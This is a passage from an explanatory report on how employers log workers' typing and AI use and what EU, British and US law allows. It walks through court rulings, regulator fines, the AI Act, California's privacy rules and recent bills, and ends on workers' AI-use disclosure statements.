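The distortion also depends on what the employer counts. Suppose the analyst would normally let an agent write 60 lines of a 100-line script. Her firm's choice of measure could change how she works without changing the quality of the script. If the firm rewards token use, she can have the agent build three prototypes and delete them, which multiplies her token count but leaves the AI's share of the finished script at 60%. If it rewards a high AI share, she can let the agent write 80 lines, including some she could have written faster herself.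 If it rewards a high human share, she can make a trivial change to 20 of the agent's lines, and a tool that credits edited lines to the person will report an AI share of 40%.

Comparisons over time have the same problem, because the incentives can change within months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T had begun to cap their employees' AI use to save money. If token counts at such a company halved between April and July, it would be hard to tell whether people had found AI less useful, stopped wasting it or reached the cap.

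Comparisons between people could be unfair too. If co-workers penalise women and older workers more for using AI, as Acar and colleagues found, these workers have more reason to hide it, and a log would understate their use the most. But Almog found that men and women reacted to visibility in much the same way, as did workers of different ethnicities and levels of education, though he didn't report results by age.

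If the analyst's bonus grows with her share of the report, she will be better off turning down some of the assistant's good suggestions. Workers in Almog's study turned down good suggestions for the chance of one more $20 job.

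## What do European Union and British law allow?

European Union law lets employers keep keystroke logs, screen recordings and AI logs of people's work only if they can justify them, and an employer can hardly justify an intrusive log that doesn't serve its purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. Britain kept nearly the same rules when it left the EU. The need to justify such records may be one reason Meta installed its tracking software only on the computers of US staff.

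### Seven steps

An employer who wants to monitor staff has to do roughly the following:

1. State the purpose before collecting anything. "Productivity" is too vague, but "telling the client which paragraphs an AI wrote" is specific enough. Any later use for an incompatible purpose needs its own justification.
2. Choose one of the GDPR's six legal bases. Employers who monitor staff usually rely on their "legitimate interests".
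3. Show that the monitoring is necessary. It has to achieve the purpose, and no less intrusive method should do the job about as well.
4. Show that it is proportionate. Even necessary monitoring is unlawful if the harm to employees' interests and rights outweighs the employer's interest.
5. Minimise the data, by collecting only what the purpose needs and deleting it when the need has passed.
6. Carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them, if the monitoring is likely to put people at high risk. If a high risk would remain, the employer must consult the regulator.
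7. Tell employees what the firm records, why, for how long, and who will receive the data.

Employers who try to avoid all this by asking staff to sign a consent form rarely succeed. Consent counts only if people can refuse without suffering for it, and an analyst whose manager hands her a form will probably feel that she can't. European regulators therefore accept employees' consent only in exceptional cases. Even if her consent were valid, she could withdraw it at any time, and the firm would have to stop recording her.

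### Logging every key the analyst presses

Suppose the analyst's firm is in the EU and wants to log all her typing to work out how much of each report is hers and set her bonus based on that. The purpose is clear, and the firm has a real interest in knowing what it is paying for.

It would probably fail the necessity test, because a keystroke log is poor evidence of where the words came from. The firm could learn more, and intrude less, by reading the report's version history or asking her how she wrote it.

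The firm would also collect far too much. If she presses 20,000 keys a day and 4,000 of them go into the report, the other 80% of the log is emails, searches, passwords and messages to friends. Logging only what she types in the report would solve that problem.

The GDPR prohibits using health data, or using biometric data to identify someone, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Biometric data include behavioural traits, so typing rhythm can fall under this rule. Storing the times of key presses doesn't automatically break it, but a firm would probably need an exception if it used an employee's rhythm to check that she, and not a colleague, was typing. It would certainly need one to look for signs of Parkinson's disease.

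The firm also couldn't normally let the software alone set her bonus. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, and a manager's approval doesn't count as human involvement if the manager approves every score without looking at it. Fines can be very large. In *Décisions automatisées*, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, announced one of nearly €825 million against Uber.

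The analyst could also ask for a copy of her data. At 20,000 key presses a day, a 220-day working year produces 4.4 million, and the firm would have to find them all and protect any information about other people.

### Logging only what the AI produced

Now suppose the firm logs only the AI's output: the file, the lines the assistant wrote, the model and the time. The log is still personal data, because it is stored with files that carry the analyst's name, but the firm could defend keeping it much more easily.

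If the purpose is to tell the client which parts an AI wrote, the log records only what is needed. It might contain 40 entries a month instead of 440,000 key presses, and it shows nothing about her emails or health. The firm could keep it for as long as the client might question the report, then delete it. The firm would be wise to do an impact assessment, which would be short, because European regulators treat employees as vulnerable in this context. None of the leading decisions concerns a log like this, so one can only predict whether it is legal.

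The firm could lose this advantage by using the log to decide her bonus. The log shows the AI's share of the lines, which is a poor measure of her contribution, so the firm would be reusing the data for a purpose they don't suit. It could also lose the advantage by adding her prompts to the log. They are relevant to judging her contribution, but they would also show what she didn't understand and whose letters she pasted in. The firm would have a better case for reading the conversation behind one disputed report than for storing every conversation its staff have.

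### Private messages: *Bărbulescu v. Romania*

The best-known European ruling on monitoring at work comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which isn't an EU court. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including Britain. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence.

Bogdan Bărbulescu worked for a private company in Romania and set up a Yahoo Messenger account to help its clients. According to the American Society of International Law, the company monitored the account, found his conversations with his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him in 2007. The company had banned personal use of its equipment, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In September 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated Article 8, as the court's *Monitoring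 of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017) reports. The ruling reversed an earlier decision by a smaller panel of the same court, as Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) also describes.

The judgment lists what national courts should consider in such cases:

- whether the employer told the employee clearly, in advance, that it might monitor communications and how;
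- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
- what its reasons were, which have to be stronger for reading messages than for recording that someone sent them;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result, and whether the employer used the data for its stated purpose;
- what safeguards the employee had.

Under the ruling, employers can still read messages in some cases. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to check, among other things, whether Bărbulescu knew in advance how far the monitoring went. It also said that an employer's rules can't reduce private social life at work to zero.

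The distinction between a message's content and the fact that someone sent it also applies to agent traces. A list of line ranges is like a phone bill, and a stored conversation is like a recording of the call. Judges might not treat a chat with an AI as correspondence, since no other person is involved, but prompts can easily reveal as much about someone's private life as a message to a relative.

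### A keylogger in Germany

In July 2017, six weeks before that ruling, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided a case about keystroke logging. A web developer had worked for a company since 2011. In April 2015 the company told its staff that it would log all internet traffic and the use of its systems, according to *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017), a German legal news report. It then installed software that recorded every keystroke and took screenshots at intervals. Global Compliance News (2017) points out that the company didn't suspect any particular employee of wrongdoing.

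The developer admitted programming a computer game and writing emails for his father's company at work, but said this had taken little time and mostly happened during breaks. His account didn't seem to match the log, and the company dismissed him immediately, according to Orrick's *Germany*. He won in the lower courts and in the Federal Labour Court, which ruled that an employer may not covertly record all of an employee's typing unless concrete facts point to a crime or another serious breach of duty by that employee. The company therefore couldn't use the log as evidence.

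This makes it very hard to justify logging typing as a routine check on authorship, because wanting to know who wrote a report isn't a suspicion about a particular person. The company had warned staff that it would log their use of its systems, but that didn't make the logging lawful.

A month earlier, however, the Bundesarbeitsgericht had said in *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), a case about an employee whom a detective had followed, that covert monitoring can be lawful if facts support a concrete suspicion of serious misconduct. If a client had sent the analyst's firm proof that she was selling its data, the firm might be allowed to log her computer use for a limited time.

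Both rulings applied section 32 of the old German data protection act, which tied monitoring to what was necessary for the employment relationship. Section 26 of a new act replaced it in May 2018. Mondaq's *Digital Surveillance In The Workplace* explains that "necessity" in these rules means proportionality. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice cast doubt on a nearly identical provision in the state of Hesse because it added nothing to the GDPR, so German employers now have good reason to rely on the GDPR directly.

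German courts don't exclude all unlawfully collected evidence. In 2023 the Federal Labour Court let an employer use footage from openly installed cameras to prove deliberate misconduct, even if the recording had broken data protection rules. An employer that secretly used a keylogger is unlikely to get the same treatment, because that is much more intrusive.

### Screenshots in a French property company

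In the case closest to the analyst's, the French regulator CNIL fined a small property company €40,000 on 19 December 2024, partly for monitoring employees who worked from home. Botchorichvili, in *France*, identifies the monitoring software as Time Doctor. Time Doctor 2 was one of the nine products that Kaplan and colleagues tested for data sharing.

The software ran on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022. According to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025), it did three things:

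- It detected inactivity from the keyboard and mouse. The company could deduct inactive time from an employee's salary unless the employee justified it or made it up.
- It compared the time employees spent on particular websites and programs with their total working time. The company had sorted the websites into productive and unproductive ones, according to Hogan Lovells.
- It took regular screenshots, at intervals that managers chose for each employee.

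Lewis Silkin's *Property watch* (2025) reports that the inactivity count was triggered when an employee didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for three to 15 minutes, depending on the setting. The CNIL noted that such periods may be working time.

The company failed nearly every step of the test. The CNIL found that the software intruded disproportionately on employees, so the company couldn't rely on "legitimate interests" and had no legal basis for using it. The company hadn't told employees enough about the software or carried out an impact assessment. Several people shared one administrator's login, so nobody could have traced who had looked at an employee's data. The company's cameras also continuously recorded images and sound at desks and in break areas, supposedly to prevent theft.

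The fine was low because the company was small. The CNIL did not name the company but published the decision, partly to warn other firms with similar software. In 2025 the CNIL also penalised 16 organisations for breaking its rules on filming employees, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures*.

A French employer therefore couldn't safely install such software to find out whether the analyst had used a chatbot. An employer with a serious reason to doubt one of her reports might be able to justify a short recording of one task, if she knew about it.

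### Amazon's scanners

A year earlier the CNIL had fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. Warehouse workers carry scanners, and Amazon uses every scan to measure their quality, productivity and inactivity. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), three of these indicators were illegal because they monitored workers more closely than Amazon's aims justified. The CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all the data on every worker for 31 days.

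Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of European administrative courts, summarises the ruling. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes the court's reasons.

| Practice | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
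|---|---|---|
| Flagging an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Unlawful | Lawful: it finds storage errors and doesn't make anyone work faster |
| Flagging a scanner that has been idle for more than ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful: it ignores shorter pauses |
| Flagging shorter interruptions, from one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful: it covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |
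| Keeping every indicator for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful: Amazon hadn't shown why it needed them for so long |

The CNIL and the court seem to have understood the third indicator differently. The CNIL thought workers could be made to explain any short pause, while the court thought the indicator was a check on whether they stopped early or came back late from a break.

The ruling is somewhat reassuring for employers, because the court accepted fairly detailed monitoring where each measure had a narrow purpose. But it probably wouldn't help the property company. An idle scanner is reasonable evidence that nobody is moving parcels, but analysts do much of their work without typing, so an idle keyboard is very weak evidence that they have stopped.

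The part Amazon lost is more relevant to process telemetry. The court accepted the indicators but considered Amazon's retention of the data seriously negligent. The CNIL thought managers could help and reassign workers using live data and a selection of weekly totals, and that weekly statistics for each person were enough for appraisal and training. A firm that could lawfully log which lines an AI wrote might therefore still break the law by keeping every entry for years in case it became useful.

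### Works councils

In several EU countries, an employer also has to deal with a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. German works councils have the strongest rights. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it would almost certainly cover a log of AI output with the analyst's name on it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

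In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that had tried to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The council lost partly because the company couldn't see what anyone did in those accounts. It would have had a much better case if the company had bought a shared account that logged prompts.

French employers must consult their works councils, but the councils can't veto a tool. The consultation requirement can still cause serious delays. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools it was already piloting until it had finished consulting its council.

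The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that an agreement between an employer and a works council must comply with the GDPR in full, and that judges can check whether the data processing is necessary. A council's approval would help the analyst's firm show that it had considered her interests, but it wouldn't make continuous keystroke logging lawful.

### Britain

British employers follow the British version of the GDPR, so the seven steps are much the same. The ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers separates legal requirements from good practice. It warns that consent is usually unsuitable because of the imbalance of power between employer and worker, and that people expect more privacy at home than in an office. It gives keystroke monitoring as an example of high-risk processing, which requires an impact assessment, and allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances.

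The ICO has enforced the necessity test. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and related organisations to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The organisations could have used ID cards or fobs, and hadn't offered staff a clear way to refuse. An employer who wanted to identify the analyst by her typing rhythm would face the same objection on necessity, because a password would be enough.

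Britain is more permissive in two respects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction on automated decisions, so firms may rely on them more often if people can contest the result and have a human review it. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. British employees also have no equivalent of the German works council's veto. Labour promised in its 2024 plan for employment law to make employers consult and negotiate with staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 left this out.

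### The AI Act: emotions and evaluation

The EU's AI Act applies on top of the GDPR when the monitoring software is itself an AI system. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban would therefore cover software that guessed from the analyst's typing rhythm that she was sad, but not software that guessed it from the words of her prompts, which would still be subject to the GDPR.

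The rule also doesn't cover tiredness, because the Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. Epp and colleagues' classifiers detected tiredness, nervousness and sadness from typing, and under this rule only the detection of tiredness would be legal.

Most other AI for judging workers is legal but "high-risk". The list of high-risk uses includes systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, as Arthur Cox quotes it. A keystroke detector that scored the analyst's reports for her appraisal would almost certainly qualify. So would one that a university used to catch cheating in exams, because the list also covers detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. A program that only counts the lines an agent wrote probably isn't an AI system, but a model that ranked staff by those counts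 would be.

The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer has to assign competent people to supervise the system and tell workers and their representatives before using it. An employee can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the system's output if the decision significantly affects her. These duties would give the analyst a way to find out why a program flagged her for copying, which the keystroke studies suggest she would need.

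She will have to wait for them until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban on inferring emotions remains in force.

### A duty to keep logs

The AI Act also pushes employers towards keeping more data. High-risk systems must automatically record events while they run, so that people can trace what went wrong. An employer must keep any of these logs it controls for at least six months, about six times as long as the 31 days that got Amazon into trouble.

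The two rules conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act requires logs of how the system behaved, and its minimum period for keeping them applies unless data protection law requires something different. But a keystroke detector's log would inevitably include information about the analyst, such as when the program scored her report, what score it gave and whether a manager overruled it. The firm could keep those entries under a code number instead of her name, and delete the keystrokes once it was too late to dispute the result. She might want the firm to keep the entries, because they would be her best evidence if the program had wrongly flagged her report.

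This duty doesn't justify employers recording everything. It applies only to high-risk systems, and an assistant that helps to write a sales report isn't normally one. The analyst's firm therefore couldn't cite the AI Act as its reason for storing her prompts. If it used AI to screen job applicants, it would have to keep that system's logs. Their purpose would be to check how the system worked, not to divide credit between a person and an AI.

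### Platform workers and unfinished laws

Freelancers who find work through online platforms are getting more specific protection. The EU's Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person isn't working. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees.

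Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Where a country has missed the deadline, a freelancer generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, but the GDPR already applies to the platform.

The analyst is an ordinary employee, so the directive doesn't protect her. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law covering all workers on algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to direct, monitor or evaluate staff. The Commission isn't obliged to do so, but that month it also began consulting unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics. Until such a law exists, her main protections in the EU will be the GDPR and, where she has one, her works council.

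## What does United States law allow?

In most of the United States, an employer can log everything the analyst types on a work computer without showing that it needs to. The country has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, and the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government, not private firms. The limits come from a wiretapping law, a few state laws that require notice, California's privacy act, labour law and a handful of new AI statutes. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, told the Associated Press that people using a work-issued machine should expect some kind of monitoring.

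### Capturing keystrokes and reading stored messages

The main federal law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012) describes in detail. One part makes it a crime to intercept a phone call, conversation or electronic message. Another part, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages stored on a server. Illegal interception can lead to five years in prison, and victims can sue.

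Employers rely on two exceptions, the first of which is consent. Under the U.S. Code (2023), a private person or firm may intercept a message if one party to it agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is a crime or a similar wrong. The analyst's signature on a monitoring policy will usually be enough, although it would have little legal effect in Europe. The colleague who writes to her doesn't have to agree.

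The second exception covers telephone equipment that a firm uses in the ordinary course of business. The firm needs a legitimate reason and must monitor routinely, and some federal courts also expect it to tell employees. Congress wrote this exception with extension phones in mind, so consent is the safer defence for anyone recording a screen.

A keylogger may not need either exception. In 2004 a man named Ropp faced charges for attaching a small recorder to the cable between a keyboard and a computer in an insurance office. In *Order re: Motion to Dismiss*, federal judge Feess agreed that the device had intercepted signals but dismissed the case because the law covers only signals sent by a system that affects interstate commerce. In his view, a cable from a keyboard to its own computer wasn't such a system. Prosecutors had argued that the typist being logged in to a national company network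 was enough.

The law professor Orin Kerr thought this reasoning was wrong, but a federal appeals court reached a similar result in 2011. According to CYB3RCRIM3 (2011), a blog on computer crime, the court held in *Barrington* that using a keylogger doesn't break the wiretap law if the signal it captures isn't being sent beyond the computer at that moment.

This test was easier to apply when people typed first and sent later. In *Scarfo*, an earlier case, an FBI keylogger checked the computer's communication ports at every key press and recorded the key only if the modem was idle. An online word processor sends the analyst's words to a distant server almost as she types them. A court might treat logging them as interception, though her employer could reply that it captured each key before the program sent it. Most employers can avoid the argument by getting employees' signed consent.

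Reading an employee's stored messages can get an employer into legal trouble even on its own equipment. In *Rene v. G.F. Fishers*, also from 2011, a company let an employee use her personal email and bank account on a work computer that had a keylogger. The judge applied the *Barrington* rule to the logging. But *Keyloggers Beware* (Gavejian, 2011) reports that the judge also ruled that using the software to get into her personal email may have broken the Stored Communications Act.

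Foley & Lardner's *Resist the Urge to Access* says many courts treat the server that holds a mailbox as the protected place, not the device someone uses to reach it. It describes a woman who returned her company phone while it was still logged in to her Gmail account. She later sued, alleging that her former supervisor had used the phone to read 48,000 of her emails.

| What the employer does | Likely position under federal law |
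|---|---|
| Logs keys between the keyboard and the computer | Usually outside the wiretap law |
| Has software forward an employee's emails to a manager | Interception, so it needs consent or another exception |
| Reads files and emails on its own servers | Generally lawful |
| Reads prompts in an AI account that the firm owns | Probably lawful, for the same reason |
| Uses a captured password to open a personal mailbox or chatbot account | May break the Stored Communications Act |

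The rule in the second row can surprise firms. Winston & Strawn's *Spyware Installed on Employee's Computer Violated Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2012) summarises a 2012 case in which an Illinois court found that an employer had illegally intercepted emails, even though the account it was monitoring received only links to them.

### Three states that require notice

New York, Connecticut and Delaware have laws that specifically require private employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring.

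| State | What the notice must contain | How employees receive it | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (since 2022) | That the employer may monitor any phone call, email or internet use at any time and by any lawful means | In writing when hired, with a signed or electronic acknowledgement, plus a posted notice | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |
| Connecticut (since 1998) | The types of monitoring that may take place | In writing beforehand, plus a posted notice | $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offence |
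| Delaware (since 2001) | That the employer monitors phone, email or internet use | Once, with an acknowledgement, or on each day the employee uses the firm's email or internet | $100 per violation |

None of the three laws requires an employer to give a reason, say how long it will keep the data or say who will see them. A New York firm that records only log-in times can issue the same notice as one that records every screen. Connecticut's notice is more useful because it must list the types of monitoring.

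State laws also have gaps. New York's covers phones, email and the internet, so it may not apply to software that logs what the analyst types into a document on her own hard disk. Connecticut's refers to information collected on the employer's premises, so it probably doesn't protect someone working at home. Connecticut employers can also skip the notice if they have reasonable grounds to suspect certain kinds of misconduct and expect monitoring to produce evidence of it.

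### California's privacy act

California is the only state whose general privacy law fully covers employees. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has given them the same rights as customers since January 2023. The law mainly applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, so the analyst's firm may be too small to be covered.

A business that the act covers must tell employees what kinds of data it collects, why, and how long it will keep them. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with some exceptions. The business may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. This sounds much like the European necessity test, but the business doesn't need a legal basis before it starts collecting.

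The act counts "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as biometric information when a business uses them, or intends to use them, to establish someone's identity. If the firm uses the analyst's typing rhythm to check that she is the one at the keyboard, the act's stricter rules for sensitive data apply. If it uses the same timings only to look for signs of copying, they may fall outside the definition of biometric information, although they are still personal information. If it used them to guess at an illness, the act's rules on health data would apply.

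California's privacy agency has added regulations that deal more directly with scoring people at work. A business must write a risk assessment before it uses data in certain risky ways, such as inferring employees' ability or performance from systematic observation. It would almost certainly need one before using a program that rated the analyst from her keystroke log.

A second set of rules covers technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions. These include decisions about dismissal, promotion and pay, and the regulations expressly mention bonuses. The business must tell employees before using such technology and explain, if asked, how it reached a decision about them. It must also let them opt out, though in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

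The dates are:

- **1 January 2026:** the regulations took effect. Any new activity on the risk list needs an assessment before it begins.
- **1 January 2027:** businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions.
- **31 December 2027:** businesses must have assessed risky activities that they began before 2026 and are still carrying on.
- **1 April 2028:** the first reports on these assessments are due at the agency.

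An employer can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a manager decide, as long as the manager understands the program's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to reach a different result. Many firms will probably do this, which would help anyone whose manager would otherwise have approved the score without reading it.

Employees can't sue over breaches of these rules, so they depend on the regulators to enforce them. In September 2025 the agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to tell job applicants about their privacy rights.

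### Why typing is missing from the Illinois law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a written release before it collects someone's biometric identifiers. Companies particularly fear the law because people can sue under it without proving that they lost anything. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

But the Illinois act limits biometric identifiers to retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Typing rhythm isn't included, so an Illinois employer could use the analyst's rhythm to identify her without a release. If its software also scanned her face through the webcam to confirm who was typing, the employer would need a release. A keystroke log can therefore be biometric information in California but not in Illinois, although Illinois offers the stronger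 remedy.

### Monitoring and organising

Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on this activity or give staff the impression that they are doing so. The law is much less clear about general monitoring software that records this activity along with everything else.

In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, asked the Board, which enforces this law, to presume a violation wherever an employer's monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from organising. Under her proposal, an employer could have defended the monitoring by showing a business need that outweighed employees' rights. It would normally still have had to tell employees what technology it used, why, and what it did with the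 information.

The Board never adopted this test. William Cowen, the acting general counsel who followed her, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The older ban on spying remains, but prosecutors no longer have instructions to seek the broader presumption.

Meta's tracking software recorded emails and direct messages while employees were collecting signatures against it. Under Abruzzo's test, Meta would have had to justify the recording. Without that test, employees would probably need evidence that Meta was watching the protest or had led them to think so.

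Some products are designed to look for signs of union organising. *SB 947* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes one that uses staff surveys and personnel data to flag groups or locations at high risk of forming a union.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Unions and privacy groups have had more success in California than in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on AI at work in autumn 2026, but others failed, including some that dealt more directly with monitoring.

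| California bill | Main provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7 | Human oversight of automated employment decisions, with notice before use | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| SB 947 | No dismissal or discipline based solely on an automated system | Signed; applies from 1 July 2027 |
| AB 1883 | No AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data | Signed |
| AB 1331 | No surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Signed |
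| AB 1221 | Written notice 30 days before introducing a surveillance tool | Died in committee in May 2025 |
| SB 238 | As introduced, yearly reports to the state on surveillance tools in use | Passed the Senate in June 2025, then stalled in the Assembly |

The source for the outcome of AB 1221 is the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill. The last action on SB 238 listed in LegiScan's *CA SB238* (2025) is a July 2026 hearing that the bill's author cancelled, and the two-year session has since ended.

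The final text of California's SB 947, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), applies to programs that use machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce an output such as a score or recommendation. An employer can't discipline or dismiss someone based solely on that output. If the employer relies primarily on the output, a person must corroborate it, and the employer can't use it if that person is unable to. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data behind the decision. The penalty is $500 per violation.

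The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, and its allies argued that software was already making these decisions. They cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those let it decide without human input. That would be 12% of all the managers surveyed, but ResumeBuilder helps people write CVs and is not a research institute. The committee's analysis has a more convincing example. Cameras in a company's delivery vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost their bonuses.

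The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups replied that the bill covered even low-risk uses and that any misstep could bring costly lawsuits. They also thought it would discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias. Newsom gave similar reasons for vetoing SB 7. He objected to notice requirements for "even the most innocuous tools" and to a limit on using customer ratings.

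Employers got much of what they wanted. The June version of SB 947 covered independent contractors, banned some predictions of workers' behaviour and entitled people to a copy of 12 months of their data. Legislators had removed all three provisions by September. The June version also barred systems that "predict or take" action against workers for using their legal rights, while the final version bars employers from using a system to "predict and take" such action. An employer could now argue that it may lawfully predict who will join a union if it takes no action against them.

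CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) bans AI surveillance tools from inferring anything about an employee's emotional state, whatever data they use. This is in one way wider than the EU's ban, which doesn't cover software that guesses the analyst's mood from the words of her prompts. Such software would be illegal in California. The act also bans collecting neural data, but that part doesn't apply to data inferred from other information, so it wouldn't cover a guess about Parkinson's disease based on typing.

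AB 1331 was narrowed the most. Earlier versions protected break rooms and cafeterias and let workers leave tracking devices behind when off duty, but the final act covers only bathrooms, according to CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026). The law firm Fisher Phillips had objected that cameras in break rooms help with safety and harassment complaints, that the bill was unclear about remote workers, and that managers and professionals often have no fixed off-duty hours. The last two objections are fair, since it is hard to say whether an analyst who answers a client at nine in the evening is off duty.

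The employers' case is weakest on notice. According to CalMatters, AB 1221 would have made them describe the data, the purpose and why this form of surveillance was needed. That is more work than New York's standard paragraph, but a firm that can't explain these things probably shouldn't buy the software. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026) reports that another California bill, which would have required employers to disclose their use of AI, died in committee in 2026. The union federation plans to revive it. Larger businesses already owe employees some notice under the CCPA, so the failure of these bills matters most to people who work for small firms or for the government.

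Tech Times UK adds that Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas have narrower laws on AI at work. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, which senators introduced in 2023, would have required employers to disclose their monitoring, but it died in committee. A coalition of unions and researchers that published a study of monitoring in California in October 2026 doesn't expect federal rules soon, according to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*

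### The analyst in New York and in California

Suppose the analyst's firm is in New York and wants to log all her typing, take screenshots and store her prompts, to work out how much of each report is hers and set her bonus. The firm must give her the standard notice when it hires her, get her acknowledgement and post a copy of the notice. The acknowledgement will also help the firm show consent under the federal wiretap law.

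After that, the firm can keep the log for as long as it likes and use it again when choosing whom to make redundant. No general law entitles the employee to see it. If a keystroke detector wrongly flags her report as copied, the firm can usually dismiss her because of the score, since most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or retaliatory. She might have a claim if her score was worse because a disability made her type slowly. She would also have one if a manager used a logged password to read her personal email.

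In California, the result depends first on whether the firm is large enough for the CCPA to apply. If it is, the firm must tell her what it collects, why and for how long, and must complete a written risk assessment before it starts. It would struggle to justify recording typing unrelated to the report. She can also ask for a copy of the log. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, so the firm would also need the client's consent to record her video calls with sound.

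Her bonus has less protection than her job, because SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. The CCPA's rules on automated decisions do cover bonuses, but not if a manager reads the report as well as the score and makes up their own mind.

After July 2027, someone would have to corroborate a detector's score before the firm could dismiss her because of it. The June version of the bill called for an independent investigation, but the final act lets the reviewer rely on the data that produced the score. A manager could look through the same keystroke log, see the same lack of pauses and reach the same conclusion. Duolingo's proctors often upheld fake alerts at first, even though they had video to check. The act also lets the reviewer use her earlier work, her colleagues' opinions and interviews with witnesses, any of which would be a better test of whether she wrote the report.

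## Can contribution be shown with less intrusive records?

An employer can learn a good deal about who did what without logging keystrokes or screens. It can ask the worker, look at drafts she has kept, or record only the AI's side of the conversation. Some of these are better evidence of contribution than a keystroke log.

### Signed statements

The analyst could sign a short statement of how she used AI. It would expose only what she chose to write, so its value depends on whether people write such statements honestly and accurately. Most of the evidence on this comes from students and academics.

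At King's Business School in London, 74% of students did not complete a mandatory AI-use declaration on their coursework cover sheet, according to a study summarised in *Structuring Transparency* (2026). Students said they feared the consequences, found the rules unclear and felt that declaring was like admitting to plagiarism. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) reports a small survey at a law faculty, where 71% of 94 respondents said they didn't indicate when they had used AI. An analyst whose bonus falls as the AI's share of the work rises has just as much reason not to declare it.

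The people who declare their AI use may be the ones an employer worries about least. *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026) argues that students who use AI in permitted ways are more likely to say so than those who misuse it. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

Disclosure statements can also be too vague to help. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) analysed 13,867 statements from two computer science conferences. The researchers it surveyed thought AI help with research design was the most necessary use to disclose, but the statements mostly mentioned polishing text and editing code. That may be what most authors used AI for, but some authors interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) said they would keep a statement "high level" or mention only substantial use, because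 they worried about how readers would see it.

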